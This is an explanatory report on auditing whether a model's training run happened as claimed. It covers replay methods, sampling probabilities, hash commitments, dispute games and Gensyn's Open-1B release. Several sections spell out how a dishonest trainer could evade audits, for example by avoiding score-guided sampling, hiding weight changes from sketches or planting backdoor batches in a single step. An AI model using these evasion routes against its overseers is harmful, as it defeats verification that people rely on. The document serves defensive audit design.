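*Hawkeye* has not yet replayed a complete training step. It reproduces the block multiplications, and another library reproduces the functions that a GPU applies to one number at a time. Attention and convolution combine many such operations in an order that depends on NVIDIA's software, and Badash and colleagues say that reproducing this order needs further reverse engineering. They leave two tasks for future work, which are building the simulators into a full model and handling runs that use many GPUs.

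### Testing gradients instead of requiring a match

*OVIG* allows the two machines to differ and tries to distinguish hardware differences from cheating. The auditor replays a stretch of steps from one of the trainer's checkpoints, then computes the gradient twice on the same batch, once at the replayed weights and once at the logged weights. The auditor compares these gradients instead of the weights because two equally large changes to the weights can affect the loss very differently, and the gradients help show this.

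The auditor also sorts the differences by size and checks 23 points along the sorted list, in both absolute and relative terms, because a single distance can hide a large change to one value. For example, if a gradient has 1,000 values and hardware differences change each of them by 0.001, the straight-line distance is about 0.032. A trainer that changed only one value by 0.03 would stay below that distance, but the largest difference in the list would be 30 times what the hardware produces.

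Before the run, someone trains honestly for a short time, replays the steps on several kinds of GPU, and records the largest difference at each point in the list. The auditor then sets the limit for each point at three times that difference.

*OVIG* tested this on nine types of NVIDIA GPU and one from AMD, with two language models, an image classifier and an image generator. When it set limits from the first 100 steps, without the factor of three, at most 0.43% of the next 3,000 honest steps failed. When it reused limits from one dataset on another, this time with the factor of three, up to 1.1% of honest stretches failed. At that rate, an honest trainer would fail at least one of 25 checked stretches about 24% of the time.

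They then tried four ways of cheating: leaving out a tenth of each batch, reusing an old gradient, secretly computing in FP16, and altering part of the input. The auditor rejected every altered stretch and no honest ones. In single-step replays, even the least noticeable cheating typically produced differences about 700 times the limit.

In a further test, an attacker that knew the check's limits added a second gradient to the real one to change particular predictions, and made it as strong as the check allowed. *OVIG*'s advantage over a check based on straight-line distance was clearest with long replays. When the auditor replayed 2,000 steps at a time, the distance check allowed such large deviations that every attack on Qwen3-4B succeeded, while none succeeded against *OVIG*. However, the attacker tried only this one way of hiding a change, and chose its targets from predictions that were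 already close to changing. Many of the Qwen3-4B tests also trained only about 25 million of the model's four billion weights.

Longer replays reduce storage because the trainer saves fewer checkpoints. For a run of a million steps, the researchers estimate that saving a checkpoint every 2,000 steps instead of every step cuts storage from about 100 TB to 50 GB. They also estimate that if a committee of five auditors checks 5% of the run, the total extra computation for all parties is 14.3% of the computation used for training. This figure excludes the initial measurements. It also looks low, because five auditors who each replay 5% of the steps together repeat 25% of the training.

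By the same estimate, a rounding log would need about 1,149 times as much storage. This setting is unfavourable to rounding logs because the log must cover the whole model, while the checkpoints contain only the 25 million weights that change.

To save more time, the auditor can compare a random sample of the gradient's values. Sampling 200,000 of the 24.9 million values cut one part of the check from 7.3 seconds to 0.04 seconds. With 99% confidence, each point in the sampled list is within about half a percentage point of its true rank. The sample could miss a change that affected only a tiny fraction of the gradient's values.

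### Choosing between exactness and a better tolerance

With an exact method, a mismatch in a properly executed replay shows that the recorded inputs did not produce the recorded weights. With *OVIG*, a pass means only that any deviation stayed within the measured limits. *OVIG* claims to detect only "gradient-visible" deviations and excludes attacks on the optimizer's values. It also warns that the limits may not hold for a very different model, training method or GPU. The result depends on honest initial measurements and an honest majority of auditors.

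*OVIG* is easier to adopt, however, because the trainer can keep its usual hardware and software. RepOps and rounding logs require the trainer to change how it computes before the run starts. *Hawkeye* could eventually let an auditor check a run that has already finished, if the trainer used deterministic software and saved the full training state.

| Method | What the trainer pays | What the auditor pays | Which hardware works | What a successful check guarantees |
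|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding log | 1.2 to 1.4 times the training time, plus 18 to 20 MB of log per 512 tokens for GPT-2 | 1.3 to 1.7 times the training time for the steps replayed | Three NVIDIA GPU types tested, one GPU per party | The same bits, but the trainer can influence some of the rounding |
| RepOps | 1.7 to 4.7 times the training time for a one-billion-weight Llama in FP32; no log | A similar slowdown on the steps replayed | Ordinary processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Apple GPUs | The same bits, if both parties use RepOps for every operation |
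| *Hawkeye* | The cost of deterministic software | 41 to 53 seconds per large matrix multiplication on one processor | Three generations of NVIDIA GPU for training; an ordinary processor for the audit | The same bits for block matrix multiplication, but not yet for a full training step |
| *OVIG* | Storage for regular checkpoints | Initial measurements on several GPU types, then replay of the sampled stretches | Nine NVIDIA GPU types and one AMD GPU tested | No difference in the gradients beyond the measured limits; smaller deviations can pass |

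## Which steps should an auditor replay, and how is a mismatch settled?

When a replay has to match the log bit for bit, an auditor can reject a training run because of one false transition, but only if the auditor replays that step. The value of a passed check therefore depends on how the auditor chooses the steps. If a replay fails, someone has to work out whether the trainer or the auditor made the error.

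### Commit first, draw later

The trainer has to commit to the whole log before it can know which steps the auditor will replay. The full order of events is:

1. The trainer and the client agree the specification, which covers the starting model, the data, and the training program with its settings.
2. During training, the trainer commits to a record of every step and saves checkpoints at intervals.
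3. When training ends, the trainer seals the log by publishing a hash that fixes all the records.
4. The auditor draws the steps to replay, using a random number that did not exist before the seal.
5. The trainer hands over the checkpoints and batches for those steps, and the auditor replays them.

Xia and colleagues follow this order in *REPLAYAUDIT*. Each record in their log contains hashes of the training state before and after the step, the batch's position in the data, a fingerprint of the specification, and a hash of the previous record. They found that a trainer could swap in a different starting model if the fingerprint was left out, use data from outside the agreed dataset if the link to the batch was missing, and forge the last checkpoint if the link to the checkpoint was missing.

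*SciCheck* has the scientist commit to separate segments of a run, but as designed it doesn't require each segment to start where the previous one ended. A scientist could therefore commit to segments from one run and submit the model from another. Checking that the hash at the end of each segment matches the hash at the start of the next, and that the last hash matches the submitted model, would prevent this.

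In the full design of *REPLAYAUDIT*, the random number comes from drand, a public service that publishes random numbers at regular intervals. The auditor takes the first number published after the seal and hashes it together with the last hash in the log. The result determines which steps to replay, and anyone with the log can repeat the calculation. The seven-billion-parameter prototype described earlier instead got its random number from the local machine after the seal, so outsiders would have to trust that the draw was fair.

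The trainer must also get only one attempt. Otherwise it could seal several versions of the log, wait for the random number, and submit a version whose false steps were not selected for replay. Liu and Sharma prevent this by giving each run a single-use number and counting an abandoned run as a failure. This rule is essential because, at 1% replay, a single false step has a 99% chance of avoiding replay on the first try, and even 300 false steps all avoid it about one time in twenty. Liu and Sharma also argue that retrying would be impractical because it would take about 100 complete training runs at that rate, but 100 is the average number of tries before a given step is replayed, not before it avoids replay.

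Drawing steps while training is still under way can give the scientist another chance to cheat. *SciCheck* reveals a fixed number of draws epoch by epoch, so a scientist who has seen all of them knows that nobody will check the rest of the run. The proposed solution is to decide separately whether to check each segment, always with the same probability, so that past draws don't help predict future ones.

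### The chance of catching a false step

Suppose the auditor replays each transition with probability p, independently of the others. A false transition escapes with probability 1 − p. If the log contains k of them, they all escape with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

chance of catching the trainer = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| False transitions k | Chance of catching the trainer at p = 1% | Replay rate needed for a 95% chance |
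|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 95% |
| 10 | 10% | 26% |
| 100 | 63% | 3% |
| 300 | 95% | 1% |

The formula does not include the length of the run. In a run of 85,000 steps, an auditor who replays about 850 of them will probably catch a trainer with 300 false steps, which is 0.35% of the log. If the run were ten times as long with the same 300 false steps, the auditor would need ten times as many replays to have the same chance of catching the trainer.

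If cheating instead takes up a fixed share of the run, the number of replays needed does not grow with the run's length. If 10% of the run is false, 29 random replays give a 95% chance of finding a false part.

An auditor can also draw a fixed number of steps without repeats, which works slightly better than selecting each step independently. Xia and colleagues calculate that drawing 10 steps from a 200-step log has a 22.8% chance of including at least one of five false steps. Selecting each step independently with 5% probability gives a 22.6% chance.

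Replaying from a checkpoint further raises the chance of re-executing a false step, because the auditor also runs the steps between the checkpoint and the chosen step. In one of their 200-step examples, with five false steps and a checkpoint every five steps, ten random draws picked a false step directly 23% of the time, while a replay passed through at least one 55% of the time.

These calculations assume that a false step always fails when the auditor replays it. *SciCheck* tested this on small models with up to about 500,000 weights. The scientist skipped the last part of training, and the auditor replayed ten segments of 50 steps. When the scientist skipped the last 10%, at most 35% of runs should have passed by the formula, and 31% to 49% did. When the scientist skipped 30%, the limit was 3%, and 2% to 4% passed. When the scientist skipped 50%, the limit was 0.1%, and none passed.

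Most of the excess came from unlucky draws, but one run passed because of a loose tolerance. The verifier had replayed a segment in which the scientist had trained for only 35 of the 50 steps. The replayed weights differed from the logged weights by 58% of the distance the weights moved in that segment, which was within the 65% tolerance.

### When all the cheating is in one step

Under the formula, an auditor is least likely to catch a trainer that needs only one false transition. At a 1% replay rate, that trainer escapes 99 times in 100. The auditor would have to replay almost the entire run to be reasonably sure of catching it. In *SciCheck*'s experiments, the chance of drawing one particular segment was between 1.5% and 12%.

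A single false step can do harm, for example if the trainer replaces a batch with examples that help plant a backdoor. A small chance of detection may still deter the trainer if the penalty is large. But with a 1% chance, the penalty would have to be more than 99 times what the trainer gains from cheating, and someone would have to be able to collect it. Xia and colleagues did not test any scheme for enforcing penalties.

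Replaying the largest updates, as in proof-of-learning, catches a trainer who jumps to a different model in a single step. To avoid being caught, the trainer has to split the jump into steps of ordinary size. A jump as long as 100 ordinary updates requires at least 100 false steps, and replaying a random 1% of steps then catches the trainer 63% of the time.

However, replaying the largest updates doesn't help much with the replaced batch, because its update can be the same size as any other, so the auditor finds it only by chance. A trainer can also use up the auditor's quota with large genuine updates, as in the blindfold attack. The auditor could instead replay every update above a certain size, but then a trainer could increase the computation needed for the audit by making many large updates.

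### Choosing steps from the trainer's own figures

Xia and colleagues use the loss and update size that the trainer reports at each step to decide where to look. They test this on LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. The auditor gives every step a score:

score = |loss change − median| / spread + |update size − median| / spread

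The loss change is the absolute difference from the previous step's loss. Each median and spread is computed over the whole log, and the spread is based on the median distance from the median, so a few extreme steps hardly affect it. The auditor draws 80% of the sample at random from the 15% of steps with the highest scores, and the rest from all the steps not yet chosen. A high score only makes a step more likely to be replayed, and whether the step passes depends only on the replay.

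In a log of 200 steps, the high-scoring group has 30. A sample of ten takes eight steps from the group and two from the remaining 192. The researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter model with five false steps in each run. In three runs they multiplied the learning rate by four at those steps, and in three others they skipped the weight update:

| How the auditor draws | Type of cheating | False steps in the high-scoring group | Chance of hitting one with ten draws | Draws needed for a 90% chance |
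|---|---|---|---|---|
| By score | Learning rate × 4 | 3 of 5 in every run | 64% | 19 |
| By score | Skipped update | 0, 1 and 0 of 5 | 5%, 30% and 5% | 92, 33 and 92 |
| Uniformly | Either | Not used | 23% | 74 |

The scores helped greatly with the altered learning rate, but they made the audit worse than uniform sampling in two of the three runs with skipped updates.

The scoring formula may explain why. Suppose the median update size is 0.08 and the spread is 0.04. Multiplying a typical update by four gives 0.32, which is six spreads above the median, while skipping it gives zero, which is only two spreads below. An update's size cannot be less than zero, so a skipped update can never be more than two spreads from the median in this example. It may not stand out at all, because the schedule reduces the learning rate during the run and many honest updates become small too.

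The loss is also weak evidence of a skipped update. The trainer measures it before updating the weights, so skipping the update cannot affect the loss at that step. At the next step, the loss differs mainly because the batch contains different examples.

The reported figures in these runs were accurate, but a dishonest trainer could also report ordinary-looking figures for its false steps. When Xia and colleagues replaced the figures at the false steps with smoothed ones, none of those steps reached the high-scoring group, and the auditor needed 92 draws instead of 74. Replay would also reveal a false figure, but only if the auditor draws that step.

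A trainer that knows the scoring rule can therefore avoid the high-scoring group, so that only the uniform draws can catch it. A sample of ten steps includes two uniform draws, and a sample of four or fewer includes none because of rounding. An auditor who wants a guarantee against such a trainer should first make the uniform sample large enough to provide it, then add the guided draws.

### What guided sampling saves

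Fewer draws do not save time in proportion, because the auditor also has to restore checkpoints and replay the steps that follow them. Xia and colleagues measured this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for 100 steps, with a checkpoint every five steps. They first worked out how many draws would give at least a 90% chance of hitting a false step. Then they timed audits with that many draws on an honest log, so that no audit would stop early:

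| Cheating used to set the sample size | Uniform sampling | Guided sampling | Change in median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate × 4 at five steps | 37 draws, 265 s | 12 draws, 135 s | −49% |
| Learning rate × 4 at ten steps | 20 draws, 189 s | 6 draws, 63 s | −67% |
| Five skipped updates | 37 draws, 265 s | 46 draws, 365 s | +38% |

The researchers had to know which steps were false to set these sample sizes, and a real auditor would not know this. All the timings also come from the same short run.

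Uniform sampling looks slow here partly because the program handles each chosen step separately, going back to the last checkpoint every time. If the step comes directly after a checkpoint, the program also replays the previous interval to confirm the loss. Checking all 100 steps took 395 replayed steps. At that rate, 37 draws would take about 146 replayed steps, which is more than replaying the whole run once. A longer run would not change this, because a 90% chance of drawing at least one of five false steps always requires drawing about 37% of the steps. An auditor who combined overlapping replays would replay fewer steps with both kinds of sampling.

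Xia and colleagues replayed 2,100 steps of fine-tuning on three models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, using the same type of GPU and the same software as the original run. Every result matched the log bit for bit. Deterministic operations lengthened training of the 7-billion-parameter model by 13% to 50%, with the largest increase for the longest text sequences. Hashing the training state and committing to the records added less than 1%.

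Hashing took so little time partly because LoRA trains few weights, so a checkpoint takes up only tens of megabytes. Hashing takes longer when all the weights are trained. Arun and colleagues report that hashing the weights and Adam values of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model took about 15 seconds on a CPU. A trainer that did this after every step would lose a lot of time unless it could hash while training continued.

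### A small sketch of the weights at every step

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma replace the hash of all the weights with a hash of a much smaller summary, which they call a sketch. The program makes the sketch by multiplying each weight matrix by a fixed random matrix with far fewer columns.

Multiplying a row of four weights, (1, 2, 3, 4), pairwise with a single column, (½, ½, ½, ½), and adding the products gives 5. Changing any one weight changes the result, so a cheat who wants to keep it at 5 has to change at least two, for instance by adding 1 to the first and subtracting 1 from the second. With more columns, more results have to stay the same. Liu and Sharma prove that with l random columns, a change that the sketch misses must affect at least l + 1 weights in the same row.

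The program makes a sketch of the weights before and after every step, along with hashes of the optimizer values and the batch. If the sketch after one step matches the sketch before the next, the next step began with the weights that the previous step produced. The system still relies on replay to check that the step itself was correct. After recording a step's results, the program hashes the record with a secret value to decide whether to replay the step, which has a 1% chance of being chosen. The trainer cannot predict the decision, and the secret changes each time, so the trainer cannot try different inputs until one avoids replay.

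When training a model with 2.02 billion parameters on two GPUs, the system took at most 1.19 times as long as ordinary training and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. In tests with undeclared, replaced or missing training sequences, the detection rate closely followed the researchers' predictions. However, the researchers spread the changes evenly over the run, which makes them easiest to detect by random replay. If a trainer put all the undeclared sequences into one step, the 1% replay rate would again give only a 1% chance of catching them.

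They also tried to defeat the sketch with a model of 100 million parameters. Starting from an honestly trained model, they changed its outputs on chosen texts while trying to preserve both the sketch and the model's behaviour on training texts. They report that the sketch detected every altered model. This is encouraging, but the test covers only one way of searching for a hidden change.

The formal guarantee is much weaker than these tests suggest. Liu and Sharma prove that a log with at least k false steps passes with a probability of at most εᵏ, where ε is the largest chance that a single false step escapes. If a false change to the weights shows up in the sketch, replaying the step reveals it, so ε is 99% at a 1% replay rate. If the change is hidden from the sketch, the proof relies on the program comparing one randomly chosen weight during the replay. The chance of catching the step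 is then only guaranteed to be at least

p × (number of weights changed) / (number of weights in the model)

If a step hides a change to 100 weights in a model with two billion, the guaranteed chance of catching it is one in two billion. Even a thousand such steps would almost certainly pass if the auditor relied on the guarantee alone. A trainer might find it hard to do anything useful with so few weights, but the proof does not establish that. Comparing all the weights during a replay would close this gap.

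A more basic limitation is that the replay runs on the trainer's own machines. The program runs alongside training, replays the chosen steps and signs the log. The outside verifier checks the signatures, the links between records and the results of the replays, but does not rerun any training.

To stop the trainer from forging the signatures, Liu and Sharma put the signing code and its secret keys in an obfuscated program, which is written to be very hard to read or change. They assume the trainer cannot copy its code, imitate it, or alter it without making the log invalid. The trainer controls all the software around the program, and they describe some of their protections against interference as "best-effort". If a trainer extracted the keys, it could sign a log for training that never happened, and the replay rate would no longer matter.

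The security proof avoids this assumption by using a zkVM, a system that produces a cryptographic proof that a program ran as written. But the speeds were measured on the version with the obfuscated program. *Training Witnesses* may therefore suit a public leaderboard, where few participants would put that much effort into cheating, better than a dispute with a powerful developer that has a strong reason to cheat.

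### Finding the first disagreement

When an auditor reports a mismatch, the trainer can claim that the auditor used the wrong data, made a mistake or lied. *REPLAYAUDIT* records a crash in the auditor's program as inconclusive, but counts missing files from the trainer as a failed audit. If both sides have complete results and still disagree, a third party has to decide.

When a spot check finds a mismatch, the third party knows which steps to replay. The trainer has already committed to the checkpoint, the batches and the result, so anyone with access to them and suitable hardware can repeat the check. A mismatch is harder to settle when the auditor has retrained the entire model and obtained different final weights, because the error could be anywhere in the run.

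Srivastava and colleagues settle mismatches with a verification game adapted from a method that Teutsch and Reitwießner designed for blockchains. Both parties hash their checkpoints into Merkle trees and compare the roots. If the roots differ, they move down the trees to find the first checkpoint on which they disagree.

In the earlier log with one weight and four checkpoints, the trainer falsely recorded the weight in C₂ as 2.5, then correctly computed C₃ from it. The auditor repeats the run and gets 2.32 in C₂, so the two roots differ. The hash A, which covers C₀ and C₁, is the same in both trees, so the disagreement must be under B, where the hashes of C₂ differ. The parties therefore agree on the weight after step 1 but not after step 2. C₃ differs too, but only because of the earlier error. A judge who replays step 2 from C₁ gets 2.32 and finds against the trainer.

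Each comparison halves the part of the run that could contain the first disagreement. For 85,000 steps, the search takes 17 rounds, because 85,000 is between 2¹⁶ (65,536) and 2¹⁷ (131,072). The parties exchange only short hashes in these rounds, and a trainer that does not supply one in time fails the audit.

This method finds even a single false transition, which random replay would probably miss, but the auditor has to repeat all of the training. It also requires exact reproducibility, because a harmless rounding difference would lead the search to the wrong step.

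### Reducing the dispute to one operation

A judge may not be able to run even one step of a large model, because the step needs more GPU memory than the checkpoint takes up. *Verde*, the protocol by Arun and colleagues, narrows the dispute further. It calls the judge a referee and treats the competing parties equally, since each has run the same training job.

The parties first look for the disputed step. Each saves a small number of checkpoints, N, during training and sends their hashes to the referee, rather than hashing the weights after every step. The referee finds the first pair of hashes that differ. The parties then rerun only the stretch between that checkpoint and the previous one, saving N checkpoints within it, and repeat the process until the stretch is one step long. For 85,000 steps, this takes four rounds with N = 20 or three with N = 100.

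A larger N reduces recomputation but requires more storage. With N = 20, each party reruns less than 6% of the training during a dispute, and the checkpoints for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model take up a few hundred gigabytes, counting only its weights. With N = 100, each party reruns less than 1.1%, but storage rises to a few terabytes. Saving the Adam values as well would triple the storage.

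The parties then divide the disputed step into operations, such as matrix multiplications, additions and the optimizer's updates. They list these in an agreed order, with hashes of each operation's inputs and outputs, and the referee finds the first operation where the two lists differ. The lists must also match the checkpoint hashes the parties submitted earlier, so neither party can change its account of the step at this stage.

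In step 2 of the one-weight example, both parties would agree on the prediction of 1.8, the gradient of −1.2 and the new v of −5.2. They would disagree only on the last operation, which subtracts 0.1 × v from the old weight. The referee only needs to calculate 1.8 + 0.52 = 2.32 to see that the trainer's 2.5 is wrong.

For a language model, the disputed operation would be much larger, but Arun and colleagues estimate that it needs about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. They divide the largest matrix multiplications into smaller ones that each need only dozens of megabytes of memory. In a shorter account of *Verde*, they suggest that a group of verifiers or a smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain) could act as referee. The referee's result must match an honest party's bit for bit, so the referee and the parties all use RepOps.

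Settling a dispute this way lets other people recompute the operation and confirm that the losing party's result was wrong, without trusting the auditor. After a successful spot check, the auditor knows that the chosen steps were correct, but anyone else has to trust the auditor's report or replay the steps too.

### At least one honest auditor

The verification game and *Verde* both assume that at least one of the parties checking the work is honest. In *Verde*, the client gives the same job to two or more providers. If one is honest, the referee always accepts its result, however many others cheat. This assumption is weaker than the honest majority that a vote needs, but the client has to pay for the training at least twice.

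If all the providers are dishonest and give different results, the referee can show that all except one are wrong, but it still accepts the last provider's false result. If they all give the same false result, there is no dispute, so the referee checks nothing.

Srivastava and colleagues make the same assumption about auditors and suggest that a client could ask a competing training provider to act as one. However, the trainer must share its data and weights with the auditor. A developer that considers these secret may accept only a few auditors, perhaps ones that depend on it for business, which makes it less likely that at least one is independent.

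The honest auditor also has to do the retraining itself. An auditor that copies the trainer's hashes to avoid that work will never start a dispute, even if it doesn't intend to help the trainer cheat.

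## Has a whole training run been opened to outside replay?

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers replayed short training runs of their own. In September 2026, Gensyn released a language model called Open-1B, along with the records needed to replay its entire pretraining, the main stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token. Donaghy and colleagues, who built it, call it the first fully auditable open-source language model, meaning that anyone can recompute any of its 80,957 training steps on ordinary hardware and compare the result bit for bit with the published record. But as of October 2026, nobody outside Gensyn appears to have published a replay.

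### What other open projects publish

Developers often call a model open when they have released only its final weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Without the training data, an outsider can't replay any training step.

A few projects publish much more. According to the model card *OLMo 2 0425 1B*, the research institute Ai2 released all the code, checkpoints, logs and training details for OLMo 2 1B, a model about the same size as Open-1B. Donaghy and colleagues also credit the Pythia and Marin projects with publishing their data and recipes. In *Post-Training in the Open*, Feuer (2026) describes a later Marin model with 67 billion parameters, trained on 25 times as many tokens as Open-1B, and says all the information needed to reproduce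 it is public.

An outsider who follows one of these recipes on different hardware can expect a similar model, but not identical weights. If the checkpoints contain the full training state, the outsider could replay the training between two of them and accept small differences. But that check would have the same weaknesses as proof-of-learning.

### What Gensyn released

Besides the final model, Donaghy and colleagues list the following:

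- the pretraining dataset, about 450 billion tokens from four public collections of web pages, code, and scientific and mathematical text;
- the code for training and evaluating the model;
- a checkpoint for every 100 steps;
- a hash for every step, which covers the batch, the gradients, the weights and the optimizer values;
- an audit program that runs on NVIDIA GPUs, Apple computers and ordinary processors.

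Open-1B has a hash for every step but a checkpoint only for every hundredth, because checkpoints take up so much storage. The model has 1.61 billion weights at two bytes each, and Adam adds two four-byte values per weight, so one checkpoint is about 16 GB. The 810 or so checkpoints total about 13 TB. Saving one at every step would have taken 1,300 TB.

Because the whole record is public, auditors can pick any step to check without telling Gensyn. If Gensyn later changed a hash, anyone with an earlier copy of the record could show the change.

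### One data order for any number of GPUs

To replay a step, an auditor needs the exact tokens the cluster used. Donaghy and colleagues therefore define the data as a single sequence that does not depend on the cluster. Three random-number generators determine this sequence. The first picks which of the four collections supplies the next document, the second shuffles the files within each collection, and the third shuffles the documents within each file. All three get their starting values from fixed facts about the run, such as its seed (42) and the names of the collections.

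The program joins the chosen documents end to end and cuts the result into windows of 4,097 tokens. The model makes 4,096 predictions per window, one for each token except the first. A fixed schedule assigns a range of windows to each step.

The program only then divides the windows among the GPUs, in rotation. With 48 GPUs, each takes every 48th window. Changing the number of GPUs changes which windows each one takes, but not which windows the step uses. If an auditor has only one GPU, it takes all of the step's windows.

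The checkpoint includes the position in this sequence, so the auditor does not have to generate the sequence from the beginning. For most of the run, 100 steps use about 470 million tokens, or roughly 0.1% of the dataset.

### How one machine replays the work of 48 GPUs

The cluster had six machines, or nodes, with eight GPUs each. In the main part of the run, each GPU processed six small batches of four windows per step, which makes 288 small batches in total. A single device can process these one after another, but it also has to add up the 288 gradients in the cluster's order. The cluster adds them in three stages:

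1. Each GPU adds up the gradients from its own six batches.
2. Within each node, the program adds the eight GPUs' totals in order, from first to last.
3. Across the six nodes, it adds the totals in pairs, and then adds the results.

For the last two stages, Donaghy and colleagues replaced NVIDIA's standard communication software with versions that add numbers in a fixed order. Within a node, for example, the GPUs first exchange their numbers without doing any arithmetic, and then each GPU adds its share in that order.

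If the six node totals are g₁ to g₆, the cluster computes

((g₁ + g₂) + (g₃ + g₄)) + (g₅ + g₆)

If one total is 1.00 and five others are 0.004 each, and every sum is rounded to three significant digits as in the earlier example, this order gives 1.02, whereas adding the small totals to 1.00 one at a time gives 1.00.

The audit program reproduces this order without storing all six totals. It works through the nodes in sequence and merges two sums as soon as they cover the same number of nodes. After node 2 it merges g₁ and g₂. After node 4 it merges g₃ and g₄, then adds the result to g₁ + g₂. With six nodes, it keeps at most three sums at a time, and it can move any it isn't using to disk.

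To average gradients, the auditor's machine must also multiply by a rounded reciprocal, as the cluster does. Ordinary division can give a different result unless the divisor is a power of two, and this run averages over six batches on each GPU and over six nodes.

Donaghy and colleagues describe the run as independent of the number of devices. This is true of the data order, but the order in which numbers are added follows the layout of six nodes with eight GPUs each. The single device gets the same bits because it simulates that layout.

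An auditor also has to know when the training program skipped updates. When the gradient was unusually large, the program left the weights unchanged for five steps. This happened twice, around steps 1,782 and 43,737, so ten steps contain no update. An auditor who replayed one of the later steps in either group without knowing about the pause would apply an update and report a false mismatch.

### What the run cost

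Training took 29.5 days, including 27.8 days of computation. The GPUs reached only about 5% of their theoretical peak speed. To find out how much of this was due to reproducibility, Donaghy and colleagues trained the same architecture for short periods with ordinary PyTorch and with several versions of their own software:

| Software | Tokens per second, one node | Slowdown | Tokens per second, six nodes | Slowdown |
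|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, 16-bit | 288,000 | none | 1,136,000 | none |
| RepOps, 16-bit | 23,600 | 12.2× | 129,100 | 8.8× |
| RepOps, 8-bit | 42,100 | 6.8× | 217,500 | 5.2× |
| RepOps, 8-bit, with a hash at every step | 40,000 | 7.2× | 169,400 | 6.7× |

They report that reproducible training takes about five times as long as optimized PyTorch, but that figure leaves out the hashing. The last row matches how they trained Open-1B. At PyTorch's speed on six nodes, the same 400 billion tokens would have taken about four days.

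The slowdown looks smaller on six nodes partly because their slow network slowed PyTorch more than it slowed RepOps. With a faster network, the slowdown would probably stay closer to the one-node figure.

Most of the extra time goes into the arithmetic within each node. On six nodes, adding gradients across nodes in a fixed order took 2.8 seconds for a typical block of data, compared with 0.8 seconds for the standard method. On two nodes, it took only 13% longer. Six nodes need extra rounds of communication because six isn't a power of two, so the pairing leaves a remainder.

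Hashing took about six seconds per step, or 21% of the step time on six nodes, which adds up to about five and a half days over the whole run. The program copies the training state from the GPUs to the CPUs and hashes it there. Donaghy and colleagues plan to hash on the GPUs instead, which they expect to remove nearly all of this extra time.

The 29.5 days also seem to exclude an earlier attempt. Its gradients began to grow slowly after about 25,000 steps, and the engineers traced this to a bug in their own attention code. They changed the architecture as well as the code, so the released run could not have continued from the old weights.

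### A weaker model

Open-1B averaged 25.4% on ten benchmarks, compared with 31.9% for OLMo 2 1B after pretraining. It did better on two of the ten, including a set of school science questions, but much worse on most of the others. Donaghy and colleagues attribute the gap to OLMo 2 1B having trained on four trillion tokens, ten times as many as Open-1B. They could not afford a run of that length because the software was slow.

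The 8-bit arithmetic also seems to have made the model somewhat worse. After 400 billion tokens, Open-1B's loss was about 0.2 higher than that of a model with the same architecture trained on the same data with 16-bit PyTorch, so Open-1B gave the correct next token about 18% less probability on average. Open-1B used 8-bit arithmetic because 16-bit RepOps was too slow, so this drop in quality is an indirect result of making the run reproducible.

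### How much work is an audit?

Donaghy and colleagues do not report how long their audit program takes, but their training speeds allow an estimate. One node with eight H100 GPUs processed 42,100 tokens per second without hashing. If a single H100 works at an eighth of that speed, the times are:

| Part of the run | Tokens per step | One step on one H100 | 100 steps on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
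| First 4 billion tokens | 3.1 million | 10 minutes | 17 hours |
| Up to 360 billion tokens | 4.7 million | 15 minutes | 25 hours |
| Last 40 billion tokens | 9.4 million | 30 minutes | 50 hours |

Most volunteers would have something slower than an H100, which is a data-centre GPU. On a device a tenth as fast, a typical step would take two and a half hours.

These single-step times apply only if the auditor has the state the step starts from. Gensyn published that state for every hundredth step. To check step 250, an auditor would have to load the checkpoint from step 200 and replay 50 steps, which takes a little over eight hours on an H100 at that early stage of the run. The auditor can use the hashes to check every step along the way and find exactly where a mismatch begins.

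The step after each checkpoint therefore takes by far the least work to check. If volunteers check only those steps, the other 99% of the run will go unexamined, and a dishonest trainer could easily predict this.

Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that one person cannot replay the whole run, which would take about 2.4 years on a single H100. They propose dividing the work among many auditors, who each certify some of the steps. Because of the checkpoints, the natural unit is an interval of 100 steps, so about 810 people with an H100 each could cover the entire run in roughly a day (two days for the last intervals). They would have to coordinate, because if each person picked an interval at random, they would miss about 37% of the run.

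The hashes also let anyone confirm a reported mismatch with little computation. Suppose an auditor's results match the record through step 249 but differ at step 250. The auditor can publish the state after step 249, and anyone can check its hash against Gensyn's record and replay only step 250. Confirming a reported match takes more computation, because someone else has to repeat the auditor's work.

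### Who has replayed it so far?

Donaghy and colleagues report results only from replays they ran themselves. Engineering problems interrupted the run six times, and each time the researchers restarted it from the latest checkpoint. The cluster then repeated the steps it had already done after that checkpoint, and the researchers compared the new hashes with the old ones to validate the restart.

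This is useful evidence that the run repeats exactly and that the checkpoints are complete. But if the cluster saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, the six restarts repeated fewer than 600 steps, or less than 1% of the run. They also took place on the original cluster, so they do not test the central claim that a laptop or a single GPU of another type can reproduce the bits that 48 H100s produced. The design gives good reasons to expect a match, but Donaghy and colleagues do not report replaying any step of this run on such a machine.

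No one outside the company seems to have publicly reported a certified step, a mismatch or even a failed attempt at replay. The release is recent, so this may change. For now, the lack of reported mismatches is very weak evidence that the log is correct, because there is no sign that anyone has looked for any.

A poster on the underlying method, *Verification of Machine Learning Programs via Bitwise-Reproducible Operators* (Arun, St Arnaud and colleagues, 2026), won the Best Poster Award at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference. But nine of the ten people named on the poster work with Gensyn, and the award did not involve an audit of Open-1B.

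### Can an audit be independent of Gensyn?

All nine people who wrote the Open-1B paper work for Gensyn, which has a financial interest in the result. Its network lets people sell computing power to strangers, and Arun and colleagues explain that this requires a way to check the work of unvetted suppliers. Ortega, Decker and Boneville present another Gensyn product that uses RepOps, a package for reproducing a model's answers exactly on different hardware. Gensyn also has a cryptocurrency token, and when the token sale opened in December 2025, the company promoted the network partly on its "deterministic verification". In a later disclosure for token holders, Gensyn explains that part of the trading fees from its prediction markets is used to buy back tokens, and that these markets rely on AI decisions that anyone can rerun.

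None of this suggests the log is false. A company that sells verification has a strong reason to get the record right, because a public mismatch would embarrass it. But anyone who holds the token benefits from good news about the technology, so an outside auditor may not be independent.

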